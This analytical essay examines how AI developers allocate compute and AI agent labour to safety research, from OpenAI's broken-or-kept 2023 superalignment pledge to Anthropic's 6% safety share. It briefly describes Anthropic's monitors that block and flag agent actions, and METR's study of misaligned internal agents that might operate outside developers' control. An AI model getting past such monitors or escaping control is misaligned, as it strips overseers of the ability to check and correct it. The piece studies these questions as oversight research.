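Whether OpenAI broke the pledge depends on how much compute it owed the team and when. If it owed a fifth of the 2023 stock from the beginning, it broke the pledge, according to everyone Kahn spoke to. If it owed 5% a year, the answer depends on what the 1 to 2% is a percentage of. With capacity tripling every year, OpenAI would have had about two and a half times its 2023 stock by the time the team ended, and 2% of that is about 5% of the 2023 stock, roughly what it owed. If the 1 to 2% refers to the 2023 stock, OpenAI fell well short. If OpenAI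 always meant to deliver most of the compute in the last year, it had not broken the pledge by May 2024.

The last of these is an implausible account of what OpenAI led people to expect. When a company gives a new team four years to solve a problem and promises it a fifth of the company's compute, the researchers would not ordinarily expect to wait until year four to get it. Still, the four years run until July 2027, so the literal deadline has not passed. That deadline is eight months before March 2028, OpenAI's target for a full automated AI researcher. Even if OpenAI keeps the pledge, it may expire before the kind of system the compute was meant to power exists.

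### The end of the team

In November 2023, Sutskever, an OpenAI board member, voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board. He remained an employee for another six months but, according to Kahn's sources, played no part in running the team. They said he had been its only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute.

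Five of the sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to fire Sam Altman. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. In both accounts, the public pledge did not protect the team's compute, which either depended on Ilya Sutskever's standing with his colleagues or never arrived.

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike announced his own later that week. OpenAI then told the rest of the team that it was disbanding the group and reassigning its members within the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in a joint post and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones, and called for "harmony of safety and capabilities". They did not say how much compute the team had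 received.

Disbanding a safety team doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of safety research. Several AI safety experts told The Information that separating superalignment from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a mistake from the beginning. Pachocki, who took over from Sutskever as chief scientist, would presumably agree, since he thinks progress on alignment and capabilities is intertwined. But while the team existed, its members could compare its budget with the pledge, and unfortunately there was no single budget to compare after OpenAI spread the researchers around.

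Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 remained by August. This is one former employee's count, and he had left four months earlier. He also said that some of the remaining Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

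OpenAI later also closed its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the team, testified about the closure in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, she said she left because she saw no other job at the company where she could do the work she wanted. The site also reported that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would disband the Superalignment team too, which conflicts with the reports from May 2024. Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness, but she was testifying under oath and about her own team.

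Compute set aside for safety does little good without researchers who know how to use it. The 2023 pledge covered only compute, so OpenAI could lose half of those researchers without breaking the pledge.

### OpenAI's answers

On July 22, 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman with twelve questions about safety and employment at OpenAI. They first asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what the actual percentage was.

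The senators asked for a percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to keep its promise, so the company could avoid giving one by saying that it did. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He gave no figure for the compute used so far. He also wrote that OpenAI had always intended the commitment for safety efforts across the company, not for one particular team.

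The 2023 announcement supports Kwon's point about the team. In it, OpenAI promised compute for solving superintelligence alignment, called the new team its "chief basic research bet", and said that many other teams would contribute. A low figure for the Superalignment team alone therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI neglected the problem.

But "safety efforts" is a much wider category than superintelligence alignment. The 2023 announcement described the alignment work as an addition to what OpenAI was already doing to make ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, disinformation, bias and other risks. Under the 2024 wording, all of that existing work could count towards the 20%, even though a company selling a chatbot would pay for much of it anyway.

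Altman repeated the commitment on social media the next day. In the post, which NDTV (2024) reproduced, he promised "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". Kwon's letter had referred to resources that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but Altman left out that limit. Taken literally, his post committed a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, which would be a far larger promise, but it seems more likely that he was writing quickly than that he meant to expand the pledge.

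Monitoring alone could take up much of the compute pledged to the wider category. In 2026, OpenAI introduced a system to monitor its riskiest research, which adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This 20% is unrelated to the 2023 figure. If OpenAI monitored everything it ran at the same rate, monitoring would use 20 of every 120 units of compute, or about 17%. Monitoring may be very valuable, but OpenAI would have nearly met Altman's version of the pledge without running a single experiment on how to align a superintelligence.

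OpenAI does not appear to have ever published an accounting of the compute it has used under the pledge, and its leaders have made general statements instead. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman said of the company's newest model that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", but he gave no number. In the same interview he said that OpenAI had moved 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems. That is a share of a clear total, so the company can evidently produce such figures when it wants to.

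Tech Brew reports that Altman was even vaguer with The New Yorker, saying OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." One representative's remark should not be taken as company policy, but three years earlier OpenAI had been advertising for people to do this work.

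### Who grants the compute

OpenAI allocates compute from a budget that it reassesses every quarter. In 2024, researchers could request additional "flex" compute if a project came up between reviews or outgrew its budget. According to Kahn's sources, senior managers routinely rejected these requests when they came from Superalignment.

The system looked similar in early 2026. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times story carried by the Irish Times, draws on interviews with ten current and former employees. Researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits" and access to technology before starting a project. People close to the company said that over the preceding months, researchers who did not work on large language models often had their applications refused or got too little to test their ideas properly. One former senior employee described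 feeling like "a second-class citizen to the main bets".

Seniority didn't necessarily help researchers get resources. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data. People close to him said that the company's leaders refused his requests for more compute and staff, and that the dispute ended in a standoff with Pachocki, who thought the existing approach was more promising. Tworek left in January 2026 after seven years.

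None of these refusals concerned alignment research, which suggests a more charitable explanation of what happened to Superalignment. Executives may have had nothing against safety in particular, and may have turned down the team just as they turned down most projects that wouldn't improve the main product soon. Brockman described the same pressure from the executives' side when he told Stratechery that OpenAI is so short of compute that it has to cut projects, and that this was why it cancelled its video generator, Sora.

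This explanation makes the executives look less at fault, but it doesn't make the pledge look any better. A company reserves compute for safety so that safety research doesn't have to compete with products for it. If a safety team has to apply for compute like everyone else, and the people judging the applications are also responsible for beating Google and Anthropic, then the team has no reserved share, even if the company has announced one.

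Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the Financial Times' account. He said that long-term, foundational research still took up most of the company's compute and investment, with hundreds of projects that looked beyond any single product. This may well be true, but it doesn't show how much goes to safety, because work towards an automated AI researcher, which Chen mentioned in the same statement, is also long-term and foundational.

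Automation makes these decisions more important, because a safety team that wants to run a thousand agents presumably needs the same executives' approval. The Superalignment plan would have ended in a very large request of this kind.

### What the pledge lacked

In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured to date but didn't disclose the total, so nobody outside the company could work out how much a fifth was. A developer has good reason to keep this figure private, because rivals could learn a good deal from it about what the developer can train next. But it could give the figure in confidence to an outside auditor, who would publish only the percentage.

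A schedule would have been easier, because it would have revealed almost nothing to competitors. OpenAI already divided its compute quarterly and could have promised a minimum for each quarter. The compute was not due until July 2027, so an executive could refuse the team's request in one quarter and honestly believe that the company would make it up in another.

No one independent was responsible for checking whether OpenAI kept its pledge. Soon after the Superalignment team ended, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board, but The Information reported that the committee consisted of Altman and three other directors, who made up half the board. The public learned about the team's shortage of compute only because employees talked to journalists, at some financial risk to themselves. Later proposals for verified shares of compute would have outsiders do the checking,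 with access to the company's records.

OpenAI benefited from the pledge immediately. The announcement was also a job advertisement, and a fifth of the compute at a leading developer was a strong reason for alignment researchers to apply. Executives would have had to take chips from products or training runs only later, to keep the pledge. Rivals could see this too. If another developer had been willing in 2023 to slow down on the condition that OpenAI did too, it could not have used the pledge to tell whether OpenAI had moved any chips out of capabilities research.

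## How much research AI agents do inside the companies

When OpenAI pledged a fifth of its compute in 2023, agents could do so little research that even a thousand of them would have been of little use to a safety team. By August 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for about three times as many hours as its staff worked, and Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. These figures give a rough idea of how much AI labour a developer now has to divide. It is harder to determine how much faster research has become. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic trying to find out.

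### Agent hours and spending at OpenAI

Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Counting a workday as eight hours, that is 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Agents run in parallel, and the count includes the subagents they start. A researcher who runs four agents for a little over six hours each reaches this average.

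An agent-hour can be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's work. Agents write code faster than people, but an hour in which an agent makes no progress counts the same as an hour in which it finds a serious bug. The figure also covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or maintain infrastructure, and it misses some agent use because the tools keep changing.

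OpenAI also measures agent use in dollars. The median researcher uses more than $600 worth a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, those amounts exceed $150,000 and $1.75 million. The figures are based on the prices outside customers pay, so running the agents presumably costs OpenAI less. But a company that is short of chips could have sold that capacity to customers, so the customer price is a fair measure of what it gives up.

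Spending is uneven. If a tenth of researchers spend at least $7,000 a day and half spend no more than about $600, the top tenth together spend more than twice as much as the bottom half. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day by November. A developer's AI labour may therefore go mostly to the teams with the keenest users, without any executive deciding that it should.

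### What the agents do

OpenAI classified its agents' output using a list of research tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. The list has six phases:

1. Decide what to work on, what to continue and where resources go.
2. Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
3. Build code and datasets.
4. Run training and evaluations, and keep the hardware going.
5. Analyse experiments, models and outside work.
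6. Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

In January 2026 agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of everything, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

High-level planning was only a minimal fraction of the agents' output, so people at OpenAI still decide how much research goes to safety, even where agents carry out most of the work that follows.

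In November OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. "Jagged" refers to the agents' uneven abilities. Udinmwen reported that they completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models.

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours by hand, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, the researcher spends the half hour every time and does the whole task by hand 54% of the time, for an average of about 127 minutes instead of 180. But the saving depends heavily on how quickly the work can be checked. If instructing and checking take more than about 83 minutes, the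 researcher would be quicker without the agent.

Safety teams may therefore gain less from the same agents. A researcher can quickly see whether a crashed training run is working again, but may need days to judge an agent's evidence that a model is honest.

OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest in data going back to January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company's compute also grew a lot over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments even without Codex. OpenAI doesn't expect research as a whole to speed up as much as these activities have. As agents take over some tasks, the ones they can't do take up more of the researchers' effort and slow down the rest.

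The November report also covers how researchers spend their time, which could help reveal this kind of bottleneck. If agents have taken over the coding, researchers should be spending more of their week on work that agents still do badly. The report compares agent use with the cost of human labour, and includes researchers' opinions of AI and an index of the capabilities of OpenAI's models.

### Anthropic's automation index

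In September 2026, Anthropic instead asked how much of each research task AI was doing, regardless of the number of hours. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates compute. The R&D Automation Index measures the first of these.

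To build it, Anthropic sampled work records, Slack messages and other internal documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 tasks involved in developing models. According to IT之家, it grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated that kind of task was.

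The ratings use another of Epoch AI's scales, similar to the levels used for self-driving cars. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, through AI that assists, collaborates and leads, to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. At AL4, AI can do most tasks from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

If a training run keeps crashing, an AI that assists might explain an error message to an engineer, who then finds the fault. An AI that collaborates might find the fault with the engineer, and each might write part of the fix. An AI that leads might find the fault, write the fix and test it before the engineer approves it.

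In February 2026, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development. By August, it led about 26% and either led or collaborated on more than 90%, so it collaborated without leading on at least 64%. Anthropic found no kind of task that Claude did entirely on its own.

The rise is so large that moderate errors in the ratings would hardly matter, but the exact figure of 26% is less certain. Anthropic had a Claude model judge how much of the work Claude leads, and the judge may have the same blind spots as the model it was judging. Written records also capture some kinds of work better than others. A researcher who spends an afternoon deciding to abandon a project may leave only a one-line message, while an agent records every command it runs. If the sample underrepresents thinking and talking, the index overstates automation.

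Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators would monitor measurements like this one, and could check the ratings by watching people work or by asking researchers to rate a sample of the same tasks.

The index isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays. A company that runs many agents on small, closely directed jobs could have plenty of agent hours but little research led by AI, while one that lets a few agents lead long projects could have the opposite. Both companies' reports already use Epoch AI's categories, and they would be easier to compare if each included both measures.

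Anthropic's oversight data give some idea of how much work its agents do. Anthropic analysed more than one billion agent decisions from August 2026. A monitoring system that checks actions before agents take them blocked about one in 47,000 of these decisions, or more than 20,000. Another system reviews work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, but only the 50 or so most serious reach a person. Nobody could read all of this, so Anthropic already depends on AI to supervise most of its agents' work.

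### Staff surveys and METR's assessment

Agent hours and automation levels measure the inputs to research. A developer could automate a quarter of its tasks and gain little if the tasks were minor or the agents' work needed constant correction. To find out whether automation was making models improve faster, Anthropic at first relied heavily on asking its staff.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks posed by its models, including the risk that they would automate AI research. By then the models did so well on most of its tests of autonomous work that the tests no longer showed much about what they could do. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore based its conclusion about the models' research abilities mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

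That is very little evidence for a conclusion about catastrophic risk. One or two people changing their minds could noticeably shift the result, and staff at a company that sells a model may be too impressed by it or too used to its faults. Even a fair respondent would have to guess how quickly the work would have gone without AI. Anecdotes about AI's contributions to research have similar problems. In a July note on measuring agents' performance, METR (2026) wrote that such contributions are hard to measure against human effort, and that people tend to report the successes.

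METR then got access to better evidence. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

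METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to tasks with a clear goal and a clear way to tell whether the model has reached it. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

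This result depends heavily on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave METR values from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic might tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals.

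Unreleased models strengthen the case for an acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. That reading is much harder to defend when internal models are included. The result also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt, whose formula for software progress appeared earlier, had expected AI to speed things up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

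In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a reasonable concern, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help others do the same. METR was able to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

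The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Outsiders can argue about the benchmark scores. But Mowshowitz points out that METR also found no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so readers have to take it on trust. Even METR and Anthropic's researchers are unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

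### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing gain, so outsiders are least able to check this part of the assessment.

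If AI did most of the research at Anthropic, the company's researchers must have become far more than twice as productive, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has seen only the redacted report.

Models improve because developers train them with more compute and because researchers find better methods, which produce more progress from each unit of compute. If compute and methods each used to provide half of the progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If methods used to provide two thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for some uncertainty.

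Researchers also need compute to test their methods. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the rate at which methods improve is proportional to the square root of labour. To make methods improve two to three times as fast by adding only labour, a company would need four to nine times as much of it. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra's final estimate, which is very uncertain, is about ten times as much labour.

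Cotra compares this to every researcher living ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain, which is close, but staff reports are the kind of evidence that looked so weak in February. Both numbers are also imprecise, which makes their agreement less convincing.

Tadepalli disagrees about how much of the speed-up should be credited to AI labour. If AI makes researchers several times as productive, they produce several times as many ideas to test, which gives the company a strong incentive to buy more chips. Part of the speed-up then comes from the additional R&D compute. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share of the speed-up below 50%, and says the result doesn't depend on the exact formula.

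This could happen roughly as follows. If labour and R&D compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, because its exponent in Greenblatt's formula is 0.55. If METR's 80% combines the effects of AI labour and of the chips bought to keep up with it, then AI labour alone accounts for 55% of 80%, or 44%.

The same correction shrinks the estimate of how much more productive researchers have become. The table shows how many times as much labour a company needs relative to the old trend, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

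| Speed-up in the improvement of methods | Labour and compute matter equally, no extra compute | Greenblatt's exponents, no extra compute | Greenblatt's exponents, compute grows in step with labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 3.5 times | 2 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 7.4 times | 3 times |

With enough extra chips, AI would only need to have doubled or tripled the researchers' effective labour. That is still remarkable for a single year, but far less than a tenfold increase.

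Whether Tadepalli is right depends on how fast Anthropic's R&D compute has grown. Compute was already growing before October 2025, and only growth above the old trend can explain an acceleration. Even a company with a strong incentive to buy chips may not be able to get them quickly, because data centres take time to build. METR has seen Anthropic's figures on training compute and may have allowed for some of this in its 80%. METR had written in July that crediting progress to AI requires estimating how much human research and training compute contributed.

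Both sides could also be right in a sense. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had given its researchers more to test, AI caused the whole acceleration, even though AI labour did less than half of the work. Counting it that way might be reasonable for predicting future progress, but anyone who wants to slow progress should care more about the chips. Tadepalli concludes that the argument favours rules that restrict R&D compute, because they would hold back research even as agents improved. A rule covering all R&D compute would also prevent a developer from moving chips between models, as OpenAI did in August 2026.

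### What Anthropic told the public

The size of the acceleration matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. According to Cotra, Anthropic has to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase has to be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. The dispute over R&D compute therefore bears on whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

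Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said an overall speed-up of more than two seemed plausible. METR used figures from the confidential version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

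The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. It mattered only because of the threshold, and Anthropic's public wording put the company clearly on the safe side of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

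In early November Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it might "imminently" meet the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra read METR's assessment as evidence that it already had. On November 10 Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

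METR's involvement left the public better informed. Without it, the latest official statement for most of the autumn would have been "not yet by a factor of 2". But METR saw the private estimate only because Anthropic let it.

### Whose work has become faster

METR's estimate concerns capabilities. The benchmarks behind it measure how well models do tasks with clear answers, so a doubling means capabilities are advancing twice as fast. The pace of safety research at Anthropic may also have doubled, or it may hardly have changed. No comparable index measures how quickly a company is learning to make its models safe, and one would be hard to build.

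OpenAI's September report doesn't separate safety from capabilities work in its figures on agent use. Its six phases don't distinguish them either, because both involve designing experiments, writing code and analysing results. The November report is organised by the inputs, process and outputs of research, which are also common to both.

The published average of 3.1 agent-workdays could result from very different divisions of AI labour between safety and other work. Suppose a tenth of OpenAI's researchers work on safety. If they use one agent-workday for each workday of their own and everyone else uses about 3.3, safety gets 3% of the AI labour. If they use six and everyone else uses about 2.8, safety gets 19%.

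Anthropic's 26% is likewise a single figure for all of its AI research and development. Claude could lead half of the easily scored work on capabilities and very little of the work on alignment, or the reverse. Anthropic separates safety in its estimate of compute, the 6% from July, but a share of compute can't be used to measure a share of the agents' labour.

Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot study described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR studied the danger that misaligned agents inside these companies might start operating outside their developers' control. That danger is a reason to do safety research on internal agents, but the study doesn't measure how much research the agents do or for which teams.

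Toner and colleagues complain that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies, and they want indicators to be collected more systematically. The split of AI labour between safety and capabilities should be one of the easier indicators to collect. OpenAI has reported what its median researcher spends on agents, so it must already track use by individual researcher. It could add up its safety researchers' spending and publish it as a percentage of the total.

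## The share of research compute that goes to safety

Anthropic has published the closest thing to such a percentage, though it covers compute and not agents' labour alone. In September 2026, alongside its automation index, the company estimated that about 6% of the R&D compute it used from July 13 to July 20 went to safety research.

Compute is a sensible measure because outsiders can check it, unlike the number of good ideas a team has. Chips are expensive and sit in known buildings, and a company can log every job they run. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" and could become a critical tool in a coordinated slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for such a slowdown days earlier. Anthropic expects its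 numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down, so the 6% figure is for a company still competing at full speed.

### What the 6% leaves out

Anthropic considers 6% a conservative estimate, according to IT之家. It did not count work that improves both safety and capabilities as safety research. It also left out the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers, the models that screen Claude's conversations for misuse.

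The rule on mixed work could change the safety share a lot. Suppose another 10% of R&D compute goes to mixed projects such as human feedback training. Anthropic's share would rise from 6% to 16% if it counted all of this as safety, and to 11% if it counted half. The strict rule is still better for a company that grades itself, because a loose one would let it report nearly any share it liked.

But under the strict rule, if a safety team finds a training method that also makes the model better at coding, further work on that method no longer counts as safety research. The reported share then falls, even though the team is doing the same work as before and has had an unusually good result.

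Leaving out the classifiers is easier to defend. They protect the public by checking the traffic of an existing product, and the compute they need grows with the number of customers. A company could double its spending on them without learning anything about how to align its next model. They belong with the cost of serving customers, outside both safety research and the R&D total.

Counting safeguard classifiers as safety work can change the share considerably. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a developer's disclosure, in which 64% of all compute goes to capabilities research, 4% to research with minimal effects on capabilities, and 4% to safeguard classifiers. The rest serves customers or sits idle. The research with minimal effects on capabilities uses about 6% of R&D compute, which is close to Anthropic's figure. If the developer counted the classifiers in both safety work and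 the total, it could report 11%. Two companies that allocate compute identically could therefore accurately report shares that differ by a factor of almost two.

IT之家 reports that Anthropic regards the measurements as prototypes, and that comparing developers would require a common method and independent checks. For now, Anthropic decides which of its projects count as safety research.

### One week of spending

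A single week can't show a trend, and it may not be typical, because research compute use changes as large training runs start and stop. If a run using 30% of Anthropic's R&D compute finished and the company temporarily used those chips to serve customers, safety's share of R&D compute would rise from 6% to about 8.6% with no increase in safety research. In a week when a large run started, safety's share would look misleadingly low. An average over a few months would be far more informative.

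As Anthropic points out, compute also measures spending rather than effort. A thousand of the half-hour, one-chip tests that its automated alignment researchers run would take 500 chip-hours, not counting the chips that run the agents. A training run on 100,000 chips uses that much in 18 seconds. A safety team could therefore do a great deal of useful work with a share of compute that rounds to 0%.

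This is a fair defence of a low percentage, but it weakens as automation advances. If agents can do the research, a safety team can use additional chips to run more of them, and its demand for compute is limited mainly by its ability to direct the agents and check their work. A company that expects AI to do most of its safety research should therefore expect safety's share of compute to rise.

Whether 6% is enough also depends on how much compute the safety teams asked for. OpenAI's Superalignment team got a small share, reportedly 1 to 2%, but executives' repeated refusals of its requests were stronger evidence of a shortage. Anthropic's 6% reflects how much its safety teams could use if they got everything they asked for in July, but it would be much more worrying if the company turned down half of their requests. A developer could publish the proportion of requests it granted to safety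 teams and to other teams while revealing very little to competitors.

### The disputed 12%

Anthropic's estimate included a second figure, 12%, and two news outlets disagree about what it measures. IT之家 describes it as the share of AI-driven research (R&D that AI carries out) that goes to safety. EconoTimes describes it as the share of all R&D compute that goes to AI-driven research of any kind.

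If IT之家 is right, safety gets twice as large a share of AI-driven research as it does of research in general, which would be the best available evidence on how a developer divides its automated capacity. But the 12% is unrelated to safety if EconoTimes is right.

IT之家's interpretation of the 12% is probably right, but the evidence is limited. IT之家 published within a day of Anthropic's release and gives the figure alongside a careful description of the counting rules, while EconoTimes published a much shorter item five weeks later. On the other hand, EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and a company considering such a limit would naturally want to measure how much the agents already use. The 12% is therefore ambiguous unless whoever cites it says which meaning they intend.

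Suppose IT之家 is right. Of every 100 units of R&D compute, 6 go to safety. If AI-driven research uses 30 of the 100 units, 12% of those, or 3.6 units, go to safety. The remaining 2.4 units of safety research are about 3.4% of the other 70 units. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes of AI-driven research.

| AI-driven research, as a share of R&D compute | Safety compute within AI-driven research | Safety compute in other research | Safety share of other research |
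|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 units | 4.8 units | 5.3% |
| 20% | 2.4 units | 3.6 units | 4.5% |
| 30% | 3.6 units | 2.4 units | 3.4% |
| 40% | 4.8 units | 1.2 units | 2.0% |
| 50% | 6 units | 0 units | 0% |

AI-driven research can use at most half of the total research compute, because at that point it would account for all of the safety compute. Both percentages are approximate, and if the true figures were 6.5% and 11.5%, the limit would be about 57%. The real share is presumably well below the limit, since people still lead at least some safety research.

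If EconoTimes is right, AI-driven research used 12 of the 100 units, and safety's share of those 12 could be anything from zero to a half. The 12 units would be compatible with Claude leading about 26% of Anthropic's R&D in August, because the automation index is based on kinds of tasks, not on compute. A person who starts one large training run can use more chips than an agent that completes a thousand small jobs.

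### Why agents might do more safety research

If safety does get 12% of AI-driven research and 6% of all research, the gap could easily have arisen without Anthropic deciding to direct its agents toward safety.

Large training runs might explain the whole difference. Suppose people direct the training of the next flagship model, which uses 50 of the 100 units and isn't safety research. The other 50 units go to smaller experiments, with 6 units for safety. If agents drive the same proportion of the smaller experiments in every field, safety makes up 6/50, or exactly 12%, of the AI-driven total, but only 6% of all 100 units.

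Some safety work may also suit agents better. For example, a researcher can study a model's behavior by having another AI system question it in thousands of made-up situations and flag the worrying answers. This takes many model calls and little human attention. A single large project could also make one week look very different from the one before, for example if one team launched a large batch of automated alignment experiments on July 14.

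The explanation affects what will happen next. Suppose AI-driven research grows from 30% to 60% of all R&D compute, while the safety share stays at 12% within it and at 3.4% elsewhere. Automation would then raise safety's share of the total from 6% to about 8.6% without anyone having to plan for it.

The growth would more likely come from agents taking over capabilities work that people now direct, including the large training runs. This would add to the AI-driven total without adding any safety research, so safety's share of that total would fall from 12%. If agents eventually drove all research, the share would equal safety's share of research overall, which is 6% if the overall division doesn't change. The higher 12% share would have been a temporary result of which jobs agents learned first.

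One week's figure can't show whether Anthropic set the share deliberately or it arose by accident. Evidence of a policy could be an announcement that Anthropic reserves a certain share of agent compute for safety, or a share that stayed high for months while agents took over more of the capabilities work.

### What the securities filing adds

The 6% is a share of R&D compute, and Anthropic's filing to go public gives a rough idea of how large R&D compute is relative to the company's other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* uses the financial statements to estimate that paying customers accounted for no more than 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and no more than 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62% in 2025 and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, went to research, model development, internal use and free users of Claude.

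Safety research would get about 4.4% of Anthropic's total compute if R&D took the whole 73%, and 3% if R&D took only half of the total. These are loose estimates, because they combine one week of compute use with six months of spending in dollars, but they allow a comparison with Gan's model, which uses shares of all compute. The model's reference case gives safety 5%, which may be slightly more than the real share. The constant 14.8% share that Gan tests would be more than three times what Anthropic appears to devote to safety.

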